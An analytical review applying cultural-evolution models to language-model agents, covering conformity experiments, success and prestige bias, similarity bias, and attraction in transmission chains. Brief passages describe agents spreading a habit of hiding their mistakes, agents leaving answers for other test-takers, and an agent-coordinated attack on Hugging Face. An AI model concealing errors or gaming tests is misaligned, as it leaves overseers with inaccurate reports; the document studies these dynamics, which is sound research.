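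One participant shifted choices between the model's own words by 22 points, and the influence grew with the number of participants up to five before levelling off. Neither unbiased copying nor the conformity equation predicts this effect of group size, because the visible share was 100% whether one participant answered or ten. An experimenter also can't use unanimous groups to tell whether a model is a conformist in the theory's sense, since an unbiased copier would adopt a unanimous choice every time. Separating the two rules requires showing the model divided groups.

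Other experiments kept the group's answers the same and changed the circumstances. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, told models that they were voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. Each model had a stated private preference, and the colleagues it had consulted preferred the other fruit. Four of the six models switched more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. Five switched more often when the vote would count in their performance review.

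Psychologists distinguish normative conformity, which is copying others to be accepted, from informational conformity, which is copying them to get the right answer. Bito and colleagues interpret their results as normative, because neither fruit was a correct answer. A simpler explanation is that the models learned from human writing that people vote more cautiously in public, and did the same. Either way, the chance of copying depended on a sentence that did not change the visible share, so no equation based on share alone can fully describe these models.

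### Why the results differ by task

The clearest difference between the opinion experiments and the wiki is the agents' task. In the experiments, the prompt contained little besides other agents' opinions and a request to support one. Because the two options were arbitrary, an agent's only reason to prefer one was that most other agents supported it. De Marzo himself, in Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes the original set-up as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". An agent on the wiki was writing a message about something else, and its choice between "R4" and "#4" was incidental. If agents copied the form from whichever earlier message they happened to use as a pattern, they would use each form in proportion to how often it appeared in the messages they could see, without counting.

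The wiki agents may also have been more conformist than the straight lines suggest. Each agent may follow a steep S-shaped curve whose tipping point differs between pages and conventions. Averaging many such curves gives a flatter one, which can look like copying in proportion. Errors in reconstructing what agents saw would flatten it further. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents pages with controlled mixtures of forms and fitting a separate curve for each convention.

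Agents in the letter game earned points for matching each other, an incentive to agree that the wiki did not offer. The strength of the model's own preference matters in every setting. It appears as the habits in the wiki rule, as the bias h in the opinion experiments, and as the difference between near and far meanings in the sentence test. The sentence test suggests that models will not adopt answers far from their own. Yet Dolan also reports visual tests by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia in which models that answered perfectly when alone accepted plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines. Those tests used images and different models, and either difference could explain the contrast.

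### Does copying wording show copying of values?

An agent that writes "R4" because the page uses it has acquired a cultural trait, but one small choice in one setting is not a value. The agents readily abandoned their own earlier wording, which suggests that the trait depended on the text in front of them. Leaving answers for other test-takers is closer to a value, since it concerns whom to help and whether to respect the limits of a test. However, the study did not measure whether agents acquired that practice from the pages or were already disposed to it.

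The experiments on political opinions come closer still, but agents answered by repeating a short label, such as "pro-immigration". They also did not see their own previous answers, so an agent that switched may not have knowingly given up a position. According to De Marzo and colleagues, agents in a group locked into the opinion opposite to their usual answer still give that usual answer when questioned alone. The group's opinion can therefore persist as long as its members keep seeing one another's answers, without becoming a disposition of any member. It could still cause harm if the group voted on what to do.

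Even so, the two kinds of rule make different predictions about values that researchers could test. If agents copy values in proportion, strong dispositions from training would act like large habit terms, and the population would return to them after any temporary influence. A large enough majority could keep the population away from those dispositions indefinitely if agents follow majorities. To test this, researchers would need to show agents groups of peers in which different proportions hold a value, then give these agents and a control group tasks where the value affects conduct but repeating the peers' wording doesn't help. Repeating the tasks without the peers' messages would show whether any change depended on having those messages present.

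Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small steps, each close to what the model would already say, could overcome the resistance to distant answers. They did not test this. Every trial in their experiments began in a new session, so a shift towards one word could not become the starting point for the next.

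## Copying the prestigious, the successful and the similar

Under unbiased copying and conformity, learners treat every source as equally good, so only a trait's share of the population matters. People are more selective about whom they copy. A novice hunter would do best to copy the most skilled hunter in the camp, but skill can be hard to see. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) point out in *Prestige-biased social learning* that where large game is scattered and conditions change, a hunter's catch depends on much besides skill.

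*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) explains how people get round this problem. Natural selection favoured learners who ranked potential teachers and copied the most successful ones. Learners had to spend time near these teachers to copy them well, and they gained that access by showing deference. Once such deference was common, newcomers could start by copying whoever received the most of it, without having to judge anyone's skill. Henrich and Gil-White call freely given deference prestige and distinguish it from dominance, which rests on force or threats.

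Success bias is a preference for copying people with the best results, prestige bias for copying people others defer to, and similarity bias for copying people like oneself. Similarity bias makes sense when the best choice depends on circumstances that the learner and the source share.

Prestige is a useful cue only if it reflects skill, and evidence from small societies on whether it does is mixed. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, a hunter's reputation predicted his aim, the strength of his draw and his knowledge of animal calls, though not his eyesight. Among the Tsimane', knowledge of medicinal plants did not predict which men other villagers named as important for their personal qualities. Jiménez and Mesoudi, who review these studies, find it hard to say whether prestige and skill are correlated, partly because many researchers measured formal office or perceived skill instead. Experimental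 results are more favourable. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020) reports support for the theory's key predictions in an online learning task.

### How success bias carries other traits along

In a simple model of success bias, each learner observes two random members of the population. If they match, the learner copies them. If only one has the trait, the learner copies that one with probability ½ + bΔ/2. Here Δ is the payoff difference, the average payoff of holders minus that of non-holders, and b measures how strongly learners respond to it. The two members differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the trait's share in the next round is:

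p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)(½ + bΔ/2) = p + b·p(1 − p)Δ

This is the formula for horizontal transmission with bΔ in place of f. The trait spreads if its holders do better and declines if they do worse, whether it is rare or common.

The formula applies even when the trait does not cause the payoff. Suppose that half of a population of agents use a search method worth 10 points. Half of the agents also habitually hide their mistakes, which has no effect on their scores. By chance, 80% of the agents with the method have this habit, compared with 20% of those without it. Agents with the habit then average 8 points and the others 2, so Δ for the habit is 6. If b is 0.05 and learners copy everything about the agent they choose, the habit rises from 50% to 57.5% in one round. By the time everyone uses the method, 80% of agents hide their mistakes. Even if the habit lowered an agent's score by 2 points,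 it would spread at first, because Δ would still be 4. It would decline only once most agents had the method.

People seem to copy in bulk. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (2026) describes them as copying a prestigious person's whole suite of behaviours, including seemingly arbitrary ones. Indiscriminate copying is probably a worse problem for AI systems, because copying an entire prompt, memory file or set of weights is much easier than working out which part mattered.

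### The giving game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* reports an early experiment with success copying, using models from 2024 that are now out of date. Vallinder and Hughes gave each of 12 agents 10 units of a resource and paired them at random in each of 12 rounds. One agent in each pair, the donor, decided how much to give, and the other received double that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but an agent does better in the short run by keeping its units. No two agents met twice, so an agent could benefit from its own generosity only through its reputation. The donor saw what the recipient had given to its last partner, what that partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

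Each agent followed a short written strategy. At the end of a game, the six agents with the most units survived into the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies by modifying the survivors'. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the experiment five times with each of three models.

On average, only the agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer over the generations, and they did so in just three of their five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its units in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation fails below some threshold of initial generosity, although five runs are too few to establish one. In several groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, cooperation rose for a while and then collapsed. GPT-4o agents ended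 slightly poorer in every run.

When donors could also punish a recipient by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's units, Claude agents did somewhat better and GPT-4o agents did about the same. Gemini agents did much worse because they punished too often, in 14% of encounters.

The software determined whose advice new agents read, so the experiment does not show whether agents prefer successful sources. Success copying may have caused only part of the rise in giving. Selection favoured more generous agents in six generations of Claude's best run, compared with two of GPT-4o's. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had just read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, this difference between new agents and survivors belongs to the transmission term. Vallinder and Hughes call this evidence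 anecdotal and propose testing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population.

One Claude strategy from the tenth generation included a rule to give an extra 7% in the last 14% of rounds. The rule never applied, because agents did not know how many rounds were left. It may have been carried along from an earlier generation in the way the formula predicts, or the agent may have added it.

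Chassang's beer economy, a later study with a related design, had the opposite outcome. Claude agents in the giving game often rewarded generous partners, which made Δ for generosity positive, but in the beer economy giving left agents with less to invest, which made Δ negative. Success bias can therefore spread a value or eliminate it, depending on whether agents who act on that value do better under the rules of the setting.

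### Why a stronger model's label wins

Some agents influence a group more than others even when the speakers are anonymous. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) formed groups with eight agents running on each of three models from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. They gave each model its own meaningless five-letter label and filled each of its agents' memories with 20 copies of it. At each step, one random agent said a label, and another added it to its memory in place of the oldest entry. The prompt offered no reward for agreement and did not identify the speakers.

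In all seven families tested, the group settled on the strongest model's label more often than on either of the others. In Gemma 4, the group chose the largest model's label in 78% of 108 trials, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a version with two models, Opus 5's label beat Haiku 4.5's in 39 of 48 trials. When the three models were about the same size and came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, so the advantage seems to require a large gap in capability.

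Minegishi and colleagues explain this by applying the conformity equation to one agent's memory instead of a population. With two labels, p becomes a label's share of the agent's memory, p′ becomes roughly the probability that the agent says that label, and D becomes w, which they call assertion strength. In the three families with public weights, w rose with model size, for example from 2.52 to 3.44 in Gemma 4 and from 0.22 to 2.91 in Qwen 3.5. If one label makes up 60% of an agent's memory, the agent says it about 61% of the time when w is 0.22 and 77% of the time when w is 3.44. The equation is only an approximation when w is this large, since it gives a probability above 1 for a label that makes up 80% of memory.

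An agent with a large w keeps saying its original label while other labels enter its memory. An agent with a small w soon repeats the new labels almost in proportion, and so spreads them. The stronger model wins because it follows majorities more closely, and its own label is the majority in its memory at the start. The same rule implies that a strong model would promote another model's label if its memory began with that label. Experimenters could test this by swapping the starting memories.

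The strengths come from the same runs whose outcomes they explain, so their good fit is not an independent test. For the models without public weights, the same method did not distinguish the large model from the medium one. Values may also behave differently from random strings, because training biases models toward some values over others.

### Copying similar agents

Similarity bias requires a learner to know, or guess, what kind of agent it is copying. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on questions with one correct answer. Each model saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. The experimenters described the peers as AI systems or humans, as members of the model's own family or GPT models, or as members of "Group Blue" or "Group Green", a meaningless division.

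Models switched from their own answer to their peers' answer in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no group label. The rate rose to 16.7% for peers from the model's own group and fell to 7.6% for peers from the other group. In a 1990 experiment with people, the corresponding rates were 32%, 58% and 8%, so the models' preference for their own group was much weaker.

The colours produced the largest drop, with models following peers of the other colour in 4.2% of trials. Because the colours gave no information about competence, the models were probably not discounting the other group as less reliable. Humans were an exception among the outside groups, as models followed them in 11.8% of trials, which was not significantly different from the rate for unlabelled peers. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to defer to people, or that the models already assumed unlabelled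 participants were human.

Dissent also affected models differently from people. In Asch's experiments, a single person who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. When a model's own group was wrong, a correct answer from one member of the other group raised the model's conformity to its own group's mistake to 21.4%. A correct answer from inside the group made no clear difference.

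When the experimenters asked the models to reason before answering, conformity to unlabelled peers fell to 6.7%, and the majority's group no longer had significant effects on average. These biases may therefore matter most where companies save money by using small models that answer immediately.

A learner could also favour similar sources by responding to their style, without being told who they are. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed models from 2023 and 2024 two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked them which item they would recommend. Human raters who did not know who had written what judged some of the same pairs. The table shows how often the models and the human raters chose the version written by GPT-4.

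| Item | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, replied that models may simply favour a familiar style, or that the AI-written text may have been better. Better writing could explain part of the result for papers and films, where people also preferred GPT-4's versions. It does not explain the product results well, because people usually preferred the human descriptions. Laurito and colleagues had only 13 raters, with six for each kind of item, so their estimates of human preferences are uncertain. A preference for a familiar style would still act as a similarity bias if agents used it to choose which sources to read or which texts to save for later training.

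### Prestige, authority and assertion

An agent may follow another because the other gets good results, has followers, resembles it, has authority or is persistent. These reasons can look alike in a message log, but experimenters could separate them by changing one cue at a time.

| Explanation | What the learner responds to | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Success bias | The source's results | Change the reported score and keep the message |
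| Prestige bias | Other learners' voluntary deference | Change the number of followers and keep the message and score |
| Similarity bias | A shared group or style | Change the group label or rewrite the message in another style |
| Obedience | The source's stated right to give orders | Remove the title or role and keep the message |
| Firm assertion | How consistently the source repeats the trait | Hide who is speaking and see whether the influence remains |

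Researchers sometimes use "prestige" for other cues. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early study of agents trained by trial and error, each agent changed colour as it collected rewards. The paper calls this a prestige cue, but it was a cue of success because the colour showed how well an agent was doing. Agents learned to rely on others only when exploring alone carried a penalty, as the theory predicts.

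Assigned status is also different from prestige. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that the weaker of two models deferred in 78% of trials, whatever status it was assigned. When the weaker model had the high status, both models deferred about 75% of the time and the label had no effect. A label had more influence in experiments by Soffer and colleagues. Models adopted a wrong answer in 19.6% of trials when the prompt described their peers as "safety-aligned", and in 6.2% when it described them as lacking that credential. But the models saw only a claim about the peers, not evidence that other agents trusted them.

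Developers train models to follow instructions, so obedience is a likely explanation whenever agents do what another agent tells them. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent assigned work to many others. Their compliance alone does not show that they considered it a good agent to learn from.

Speaking order can also make an agent look influential. *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2026) separates real interaction from three biases: towards a model's default opinion, towards agreeing with the statement in the prompt, and towards the position of the agent that spoke first. An agent that always spoke first could therefore seem prestigious when the others were only anchoring on its first message.

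None of these experiments changed how much other agents deferred to a source while keeping everything else the same, so they do not establish that AI systems have a prestige bias. De Marzo and colleagues were able to fit neutral models to the AI-written wiki without a prestige term, but agents there had little time to earn a reputation because usernames lasted about two hours.

### Prestige among copies of one model

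Jiménez and Mesoudi predict that people will copy prestigious individuals more when skill varies widely within a group. Copies of one model have the same weights and therefore the same underlying skill, but their performance can differ because of what they have read, which tools they can use or what they have already tried. An agent that has spent three hours on a program may know which repairs failed, and another agent would save time by reading its notes. The second agent then has a reason to copy what the first knows about the program, but not its other habits. Underlying skill differs only when a population mixes models or when developers replace a model with a more successful one.

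Prestige can nevertheless arise among identical agents by luck. Suppose that two copies of a model start with one follower each, and that every newcomer follows one of them with a probability equal to that copy's current share of followers. In the long run, every split of the followers is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one copy ends up with more than 90% of them.

Deference is a more reliable cue among people than among AI agents because people have to give something up to defer. A person can attend to only a few teachers, and often gives them gifts or services in return for access. An agent can endorse a thousand sources with almost no effort, and one operator can run a thousand agents that endorse the same source. Even sincere endorsements are weaker evidence when they come from copies, because copies tend to make the same judgments. A thousand endorsements with a correlation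 of 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent ones, after correcting for effective population size.

Soffer and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's answer before it sees its peers' answers, giving weight to evidence from the task instead of claimed credentials, and authenticating identities. Authentication would stop an agent from impersonating a respected one, but an operator could still use a thousand genuine agents to make one of them look respected.

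## Attraction and selection by content in chains of language models

Content bias is the tendency to remember, adopt or pass on a trait because of its content. For example, a rumour about poisoned water may travel further than one about clean water, whoever passes it on. Researchers agree that content matters but disagree about how it makes some traits common. This disagreement is directly relevant to language models, which rewrite much of what they transmit.

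### Two explanations for common traits

Selectionists, such as Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, hold that people copy fairly accurately and choose among the variants they encounter. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) gives the example of baby names. Parents pick from names already in use, and a name becomes common because many parents prefer it, without anyone changing it.

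Attraction theorists, including Sperber, Nicolas Claidière and Thom Scott-Phillips, doubt that people usually copy accurately enough for copying alone to explain why cultural traits persist. Hardly anyone retells Cinderella word for word, yet the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother survive. In this view, they survive because storytellers who forget or improvise tend to reinvent the same memorable details. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) describes a student who corrects a lecturer's spelling mistake while taking notes, so the correct spelling persists even though the student did not copy it.

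A cultural attractor is a form towards which changes in transmission lead, whatever form an item started in. *What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell, 2017) distinguishes at least four uses of the term. Claidière and colleagues treat an attractor as a pattern that needs explaining, not as a cause. The pattern's cause may be psychological, such as human colour vision, which steers children towards the same typical red. It may also be environmental, as when local fish determine which hooks work.

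Selection accounts emphasise the selection term of the Price equation, while attraction accounts emphasise the transmission term. For example, a preference for short names affects the selection term, and a habit of shortening names affects the transmission term. But the transmission term includes everything other than selection, so a nonzero value does not show that an attractor exists. If there is an attractor, items on either side move towards it, as when gloomy stories become more cheerful and very cheerful ones become gloomier.

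Claidière and colleagues use the pronunciation of "data" to illustrate how transformation can make a variant common. In their invented numbers, each utterance of "dar-ta" leads to five more of the same and four of "day-ta", which fits English sound patterns better. Each "day-ta" leads to five more of the same and only 0.1 of "dar-ta". Both pronunciations reproduce themselves equally well, but "day-ta" rises from 0.1% to 86% of utterances within 40 steps and stays there. By the Price equation, selection favours "dar-ta", because each utterance of it leads to nine others, compared with 5.1 for "day-ta". The conversions to "day-ta" outweigh this advantage until the proportions settle, after which the two effects cancel out.

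In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) ran a simulation without accurate copying or preference. They scattered 100 items across a square. Each new item started from the position of a randomly chosen old one and moved a random distance, usually towards the centre, which acted as an attractor. This was enough to keep the population stable. They distinguish this process from guided variation, in which individuals improve a trait by their own learning, because an attractor need not be an improvement.

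### Can selection override attraction?

Henrich and Boyd built a model in which selection always outweighs attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi explain it with beliefs about the moon. Some people think that the moon has intentions, others think that it is a big rock, and learners shift any mixture of the two ideas towards the nearer extreme. If the people who think it is a rock draw even slightly more learners, everyone eventually thinks so, however strong the attraction towards the other idea.

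Claidière and Sperber replied that this result depends on two assumptions. The first is that learners prefer teachers whose belief is already an attractor. If they preferred teachers with a mixed theory, the population would still end up at the extreme nearer to the favoured mixture. The second is that nobody escapes an attractor by chance. Without that assumption, the outcome depends on the strength of both forces.

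Acerbi and Mesoudi see no real conflict between the two accounts. They place accurate copying with selection at one end of a scale and reconstruction at the other, and leave experiments to determine where each kind of trait falls. They object when Claidière and colleagues call selection a special case of attraction, because that makes "attraction" mean little more than directional change. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, sees a deeper difference. He argues that transmission relies mainly on abilities such as argument, communication and selective trust, whose purpose may not be faithful reproduction.

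The conciliatory view is the most useful for AI systems because researchers can measure how much selection and transformation each contribute when records link each item to its source. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* uses the Price equation to compare selection pressures in online collaboration. Researchers could apply the same calculation to logs of agents' messages.

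### Where a chain of ideal learners ends up

In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish worked out what happens when Bayesian learners teach one another in a chain. Each learner starts with the same prior, meaning the probability π(h) that it gives each hypothesis h before seeing any evidence. It sees an example d from the previous learner and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h)·π(h) / P(d)

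The learner then adopts a hypothesis at random, with these updated probabilities, which statisticians call sampling from the posterior. Finally, it produces an example for the next learner. The probability that a learner with hypothesis h is followed by one with hypothesis h′ is therefore:

Q(h → h′) = Σ P(d | h)·P(h′ | d), summed over all possible examples d

If the hypotheses already occur in proportion to the prior, the share of h′ in the next generation is the sum of Q(h → h′)·π(h) over all h. Since the sum of P(d | h)·π(h) over h is P(d), this share equals the sum of P(h′ | d)·P(d) over d, which is π(h′). The distribution therefore stays the same from one generation to the next. If every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other, and the chain does not merely cycle among them, the distribution approaches the prior from any starting point.

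As an illustration, let A be the rule that an assistant should point out errors unasked, and B the rule that it should wait for a question. The prior for A is 0.8, and each learner's example fits its own rule 90% of the time. A learner who sees an example of A then adopts A with probability 0.72/0.74, or 0.973. One who sees an example of B still adopts A with probability 0.08/0.26, or 0.308. Weighting these by how often each example occurs gives:

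A → A: 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 = 0.906

B → A: 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374

In the long run, the share of A is 0.374/(1 − 0.906 + 0.374), or 80%. Even if the first learner certainly held B, the fifth learner after it has about a 77% chance of holding A. The message has almost no influence by then, although each learner responded sensibly to the evidence.

The outcome changes if learners always adopt the most likely hypothesis instead of sampling one. With 90% reliability, they adopt whichever rule their example illustrates, so A and B each end up with half the population and the prior has no effect. If reliability falls below 80%, the prior outweighs a single example and everyone adopts A. The table uses the same prior of 0.8 throughout.

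| Reliability of examples | Share of A when learners sample | Gap to the prior left after each step | Share of A when learners pick the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 18% | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 50% |
| 99% | 80% | 94% | 50% |

If learners sample their hypotheses from the posterior, better evidence slows the chain's convergence to the prior but doesn't prevent it. The theorem also assumes that learners share one prior, know how reliable the examples are, and learn only from the previous member of the chain. If each learner also consulted the original source, evidence from that source would keep entering the chain, which then might not converge to the prior.

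Acerbi and Mesoudi regard such iterated learning as a form of attraction. They cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which people learned invented colour words from one another. The first person in each chain learned random pairings of words and shades. Over 13 generations, the pairings moved towards the groupings found in real languages.

The closest thing a language model has to a prior is what it tends to write when its context gives little guidance, much like the habit terms on the AI-written wikis. But a model may not choose among hypotheses at all, let alone sample them in the proportions the theorem requires. The theorem can therefore guide where to look for an attractor, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

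### What models do to texts they pass on

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced transmission chains in 1932. One person reads a story and reproduces it from memory, the next reads that version, and so on. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield applied the method to a language model in 2023. According to *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), the model's retellings favoured much the same content as people's, including negative details, threats, social information and gender stereotypes. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Chuang and colleagues that found a strong bias towards factual information, which people do not share. Both results are historical, since far more capable models have replaced those available in 2023.

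Perez and colleagues ran longer chains with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. They started with 20 human-written texts: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. Each agent received one of three tasks: to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. Each agent passed only its output to the next. They ran five chains of 50 steps for every combination of model, task and starting text, for a total of 1,800 chains.

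At each step, software measured four properties of the text. Toxicity was a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the text was to be rude or disrespectful. Positivity ran from −1 to 1 and depended mainly on the emotional ratings of words. Difficulty combined sentence length with the share of long words. Length was the number of characters.

To estimate an attractor, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the values at the start and end of the chains:

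final value = I + s × initial value

If the same rule applied to every further block of 50 steps, the property would settle at I/(1 − s), which they call the attractor's position, and they define its strength as 1 − s. For example, if I is 0.3 and s is 0.4, the attractor for positivity is at 0.5 with a strength of 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.1 after 50 steps and 0.34 after 100. If s were 1, the starting value would matter as much at the end as at the start, and there would be no attractor.

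All 72 combinations of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition. The attractors for toxicity were the strongest and were close to zero. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Three chains of GPT-3.5 agents, one for each task, started with the same angry comment to a former friend about military service in Vietnam. After 50 rephrasings, the writer was still ending the friendship, but in calmer words. The inspiration chain ended with an essay about forming genuine connections, and the continuation chain ended with a tribute to a dead friend.

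The tasks differ in other ways besides how much freedom they allow. An agent that continues a text passes on none of the original wording, so strong attraction in that task is unsurprising. Perez and colleagues therefore ran another test in which agents always took inspiration from a text, but made changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again strengthened the attractors, except the one for length.

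Perez and colleagues also varied temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. For the smaller Llama model, higher temperatures strengthened attraction in the rephrasing and inspiration tasks but not in the continuation task. This is surprising because more randomness could instead scatter the texts. They suggest that higher temperatures make the model follow its instructions less closely, which makes little difference in the continuation task because its instructions are already loose.

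A chain's later behaviour can also differ greatly from its first step. In the inspiration task, Mistral 7B at first produced less toxic text than the smaller Llama model, but after nine steps the Llama text was much less toxic. A developer who compared only single answers would have chosen the wrong model for a long chain. In most conditions, the distribution of properties moved further from that of the first step as the chain went on.

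If each chain ended at a random point unrelated to its start, s would be 0 and the straight-line method would indicate an attractor of full strength, even if the final texts had little in common. Acerbi and colleagues therefore measure both a population's average and its spread. The results of Perez and colleagues offer a partial check on the method. The spread of final values appeared to match the predicted strength, and estimates from the first ten steps roughly predicted the outcome after 50. The method also cannot represent two attractors, because it fits a single line. Positivity in the Llama chains formed two clusters, so the estimated attractor may be an average that few texts approach.

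A chain can also look stable for many steps and then change abruptly. In a preliminary 50-agent chain, Perez and colleagues saw a story pass through several agents unchanged, then change, then stabilise again. The word "magic" survived almost throughout, while "learn" soon disappeared. In one chain from the later study, where Mistral agents continued a text about a board game, the number of hashtags jumped from 12 to 283 in a single step.

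### Longer chains and human readers

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested chains in which models translated texts between English and other languages, such as French and Thai. Distortion accumulated over the steps, and adding languages or models often made it worse.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) ran AI-to-AI chains of 100 steps and had people read either the original or the final version. Readers found the final versions more polished and credible, although these contained less accurate information, fewer perspectives and less emotional force. If people choose texts for their polish, selection by readers would reinforce the models' own tendency. The experiment did not test this, because the readers' judgements did not affect which texts continued.

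*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared chains of people, chains of AI agents and mixed chains. Each chain planned and wrote a short story, then reviewed and revised it twice. The 333 human writers and GPT-4 Turbo, by then an old model, produced 427 versions of stories. Separate raters judged the stories' creativity on a seven-point scale. Li and colleagues calculated diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories from different chains with the same prompt.

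All-AI stories received higher creativity ratings than all-human ones (5.10 vs. 4.35) but were much less diverse (0.19 vs. 0.53). Two AI chains both produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. The chains had no contact, so the shared plot must have come from the model and the prompt. Someone who found both stories online might easily conclude that one had inspired the other.

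The AI stories were already similar in the first draft. Over the two revisions, their diversity rose by 0.024, while the diversity of the human stories fell by 0.11. An AI system classified the changes and found that the AI agents mostly paraphrased or elaborated what they received, whereas people more often removed or transformed parts of the plot. The small increase in AI diversity may therefore reflect new wording for the same plots. In this experiment, the model tended most strongly towards common plots when it invented a story, and later agents preserved what it had invented.

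Li and colleagues next put people in one role of an otherwise all-AI chain.

| Human role | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Revising | 0.40 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the first draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |

Later AI stages reduced the diversity that people had introduced, by 0.04 after a human plan and 0.076 after a human draft. They also raised the creativity ratings of the human drafts towards the all-AI level. As attraction predicts, AI revision made stories with human drafts more like the all-AI stories in both respects. Human plans lost less of their effect, perhaps because agents kept a plan's main elements while changing the words. Human revisers had the greatest effect on diversity partly because no AI agent worked on the text after them.

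### How to tell selection from attraction

A chain with one message per step cannot test the selectionist account. Each message has exactly one successor, so all messages are copied equally often and the selection term is zero whatever their content. Perez and colleagues' chains show how models transform texts, but not what would happen if agents could choose which texts to pass on. A fair comparison of attraction and selection needs at least three designs.

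| Design | Selection between messages | Transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent rewrites the one message it receives | No | Yes |
| Agents choose among messages, which software copies exactly | Yes | No |
| Agents choose among messages and rewrite their choice | Yes | Yes |

Eriksson and Coultas used the first two designs with people. In 2015, Acerbi and Mesoudi called this the only experiment they knew of that explicitly compared attraction and selection. When participants retold stories, disgusting details survived better than milder ones. Other participants chose which stories to read and pass on but could not alter them, and also favoured disgusting material. Selection appeared to have the larger effect, since it eliminated low-disgust material completely, while some of it survived retelling.

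For AI agents, the most informative case would be one where the two processes work in opposite directions. For example, agents might choose blunt messages but soften them when rewriting. The third design would then show which process is stronger, and the Price equation would give the size of each effect. The same conflict occurred in Nettle's third group of simulated singers, who admired elaborate songs but learned simplified versions.

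Another test is to give every agent the same starting message. Content bias can have no effect at first, because an agent cannot prefer one message to another when they are identical, but agents can still transform the message as they rewrite it. If all the messages move in the same direction after one round of rewriting, selection between messages cannot be the reason. Once the messages differ, both processes can act.

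Population records may also help distinguish selection from attraction. Acerbi and colleagues report that selective copying and convergent transformation leave different traces, and one of their measures is how much each item differs from its source. Under accurate copying with selection, new items should closely resemble their sources, whereas under strong attraction they should resemble the attractor whatever their source was. The difference is hardest to see once a population has settled, because by then the sources resemble the attractor too.

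The answer can also depend on what counts as a trait. Suppose a story contains four threatening statements and six neutral ones, and a retelling keeps all four threats but only three neutral statements. The share of threats rises from 40% to 57%. If each statement is a trait, this is selection, because threats left twice as many copies on average as neutral statements and no statement changed. If the whole story is the trait, the entire change is due to transmission, because there was one story before and one after. Acerbi and Stubbersfield's findings can be read in both ways. Details can compete for a place within each message even though the messages in a chain do not compete with each other.

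Acerbi and Mesoudi accept that no single unit is correct. Researchers should choose one before they calculate the shares, because otherwise two teams could attribute the changes in the same log to opposite causes. For values, the natural unit is probably one stated principle. With that unit, dropping a principle counts as selection against it, and changing "never deceive" to "avoid misleading people where possible" counts as transformation.

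### What an attractor for values would be

An attractor for values would be a pattern of conduct that agents move toward regardless of which value the first message expressed. To find one, an experimenter could write versions of a principle ranging from demanding to permissive and pass each along a chain. At several points, new agents would read the current text and carry out tasks that test their conduct rather than their wording. Conduct would be converging if agents at the end of a chain were laxer than those at the start when the first version was demanding, and stricter when it was permissive.

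The experiment would also need a control group of agents that receive no message. A chain may lose a principle, after which its agents act on the dispositions in their weights. This end state would look like an attractor, even though no particular statement of a value had spread. If the agents in the chain instead settled on behaviour that differed from the control group's, the messages would be maintaining behaviour that the weights alone do not produce.

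Of the properties Perez and colleagues measured, toxicity and positivity are the closest to values. In their experiments, agents drifted towards polite text from very different starting points, which could reflect a general disposition to be courteous. However, tone does not determine which values a text promotes, since a polite text can recommend cruelty. The measurements also concern what agents wrote when asked to produce a text, which may differ from how they act.

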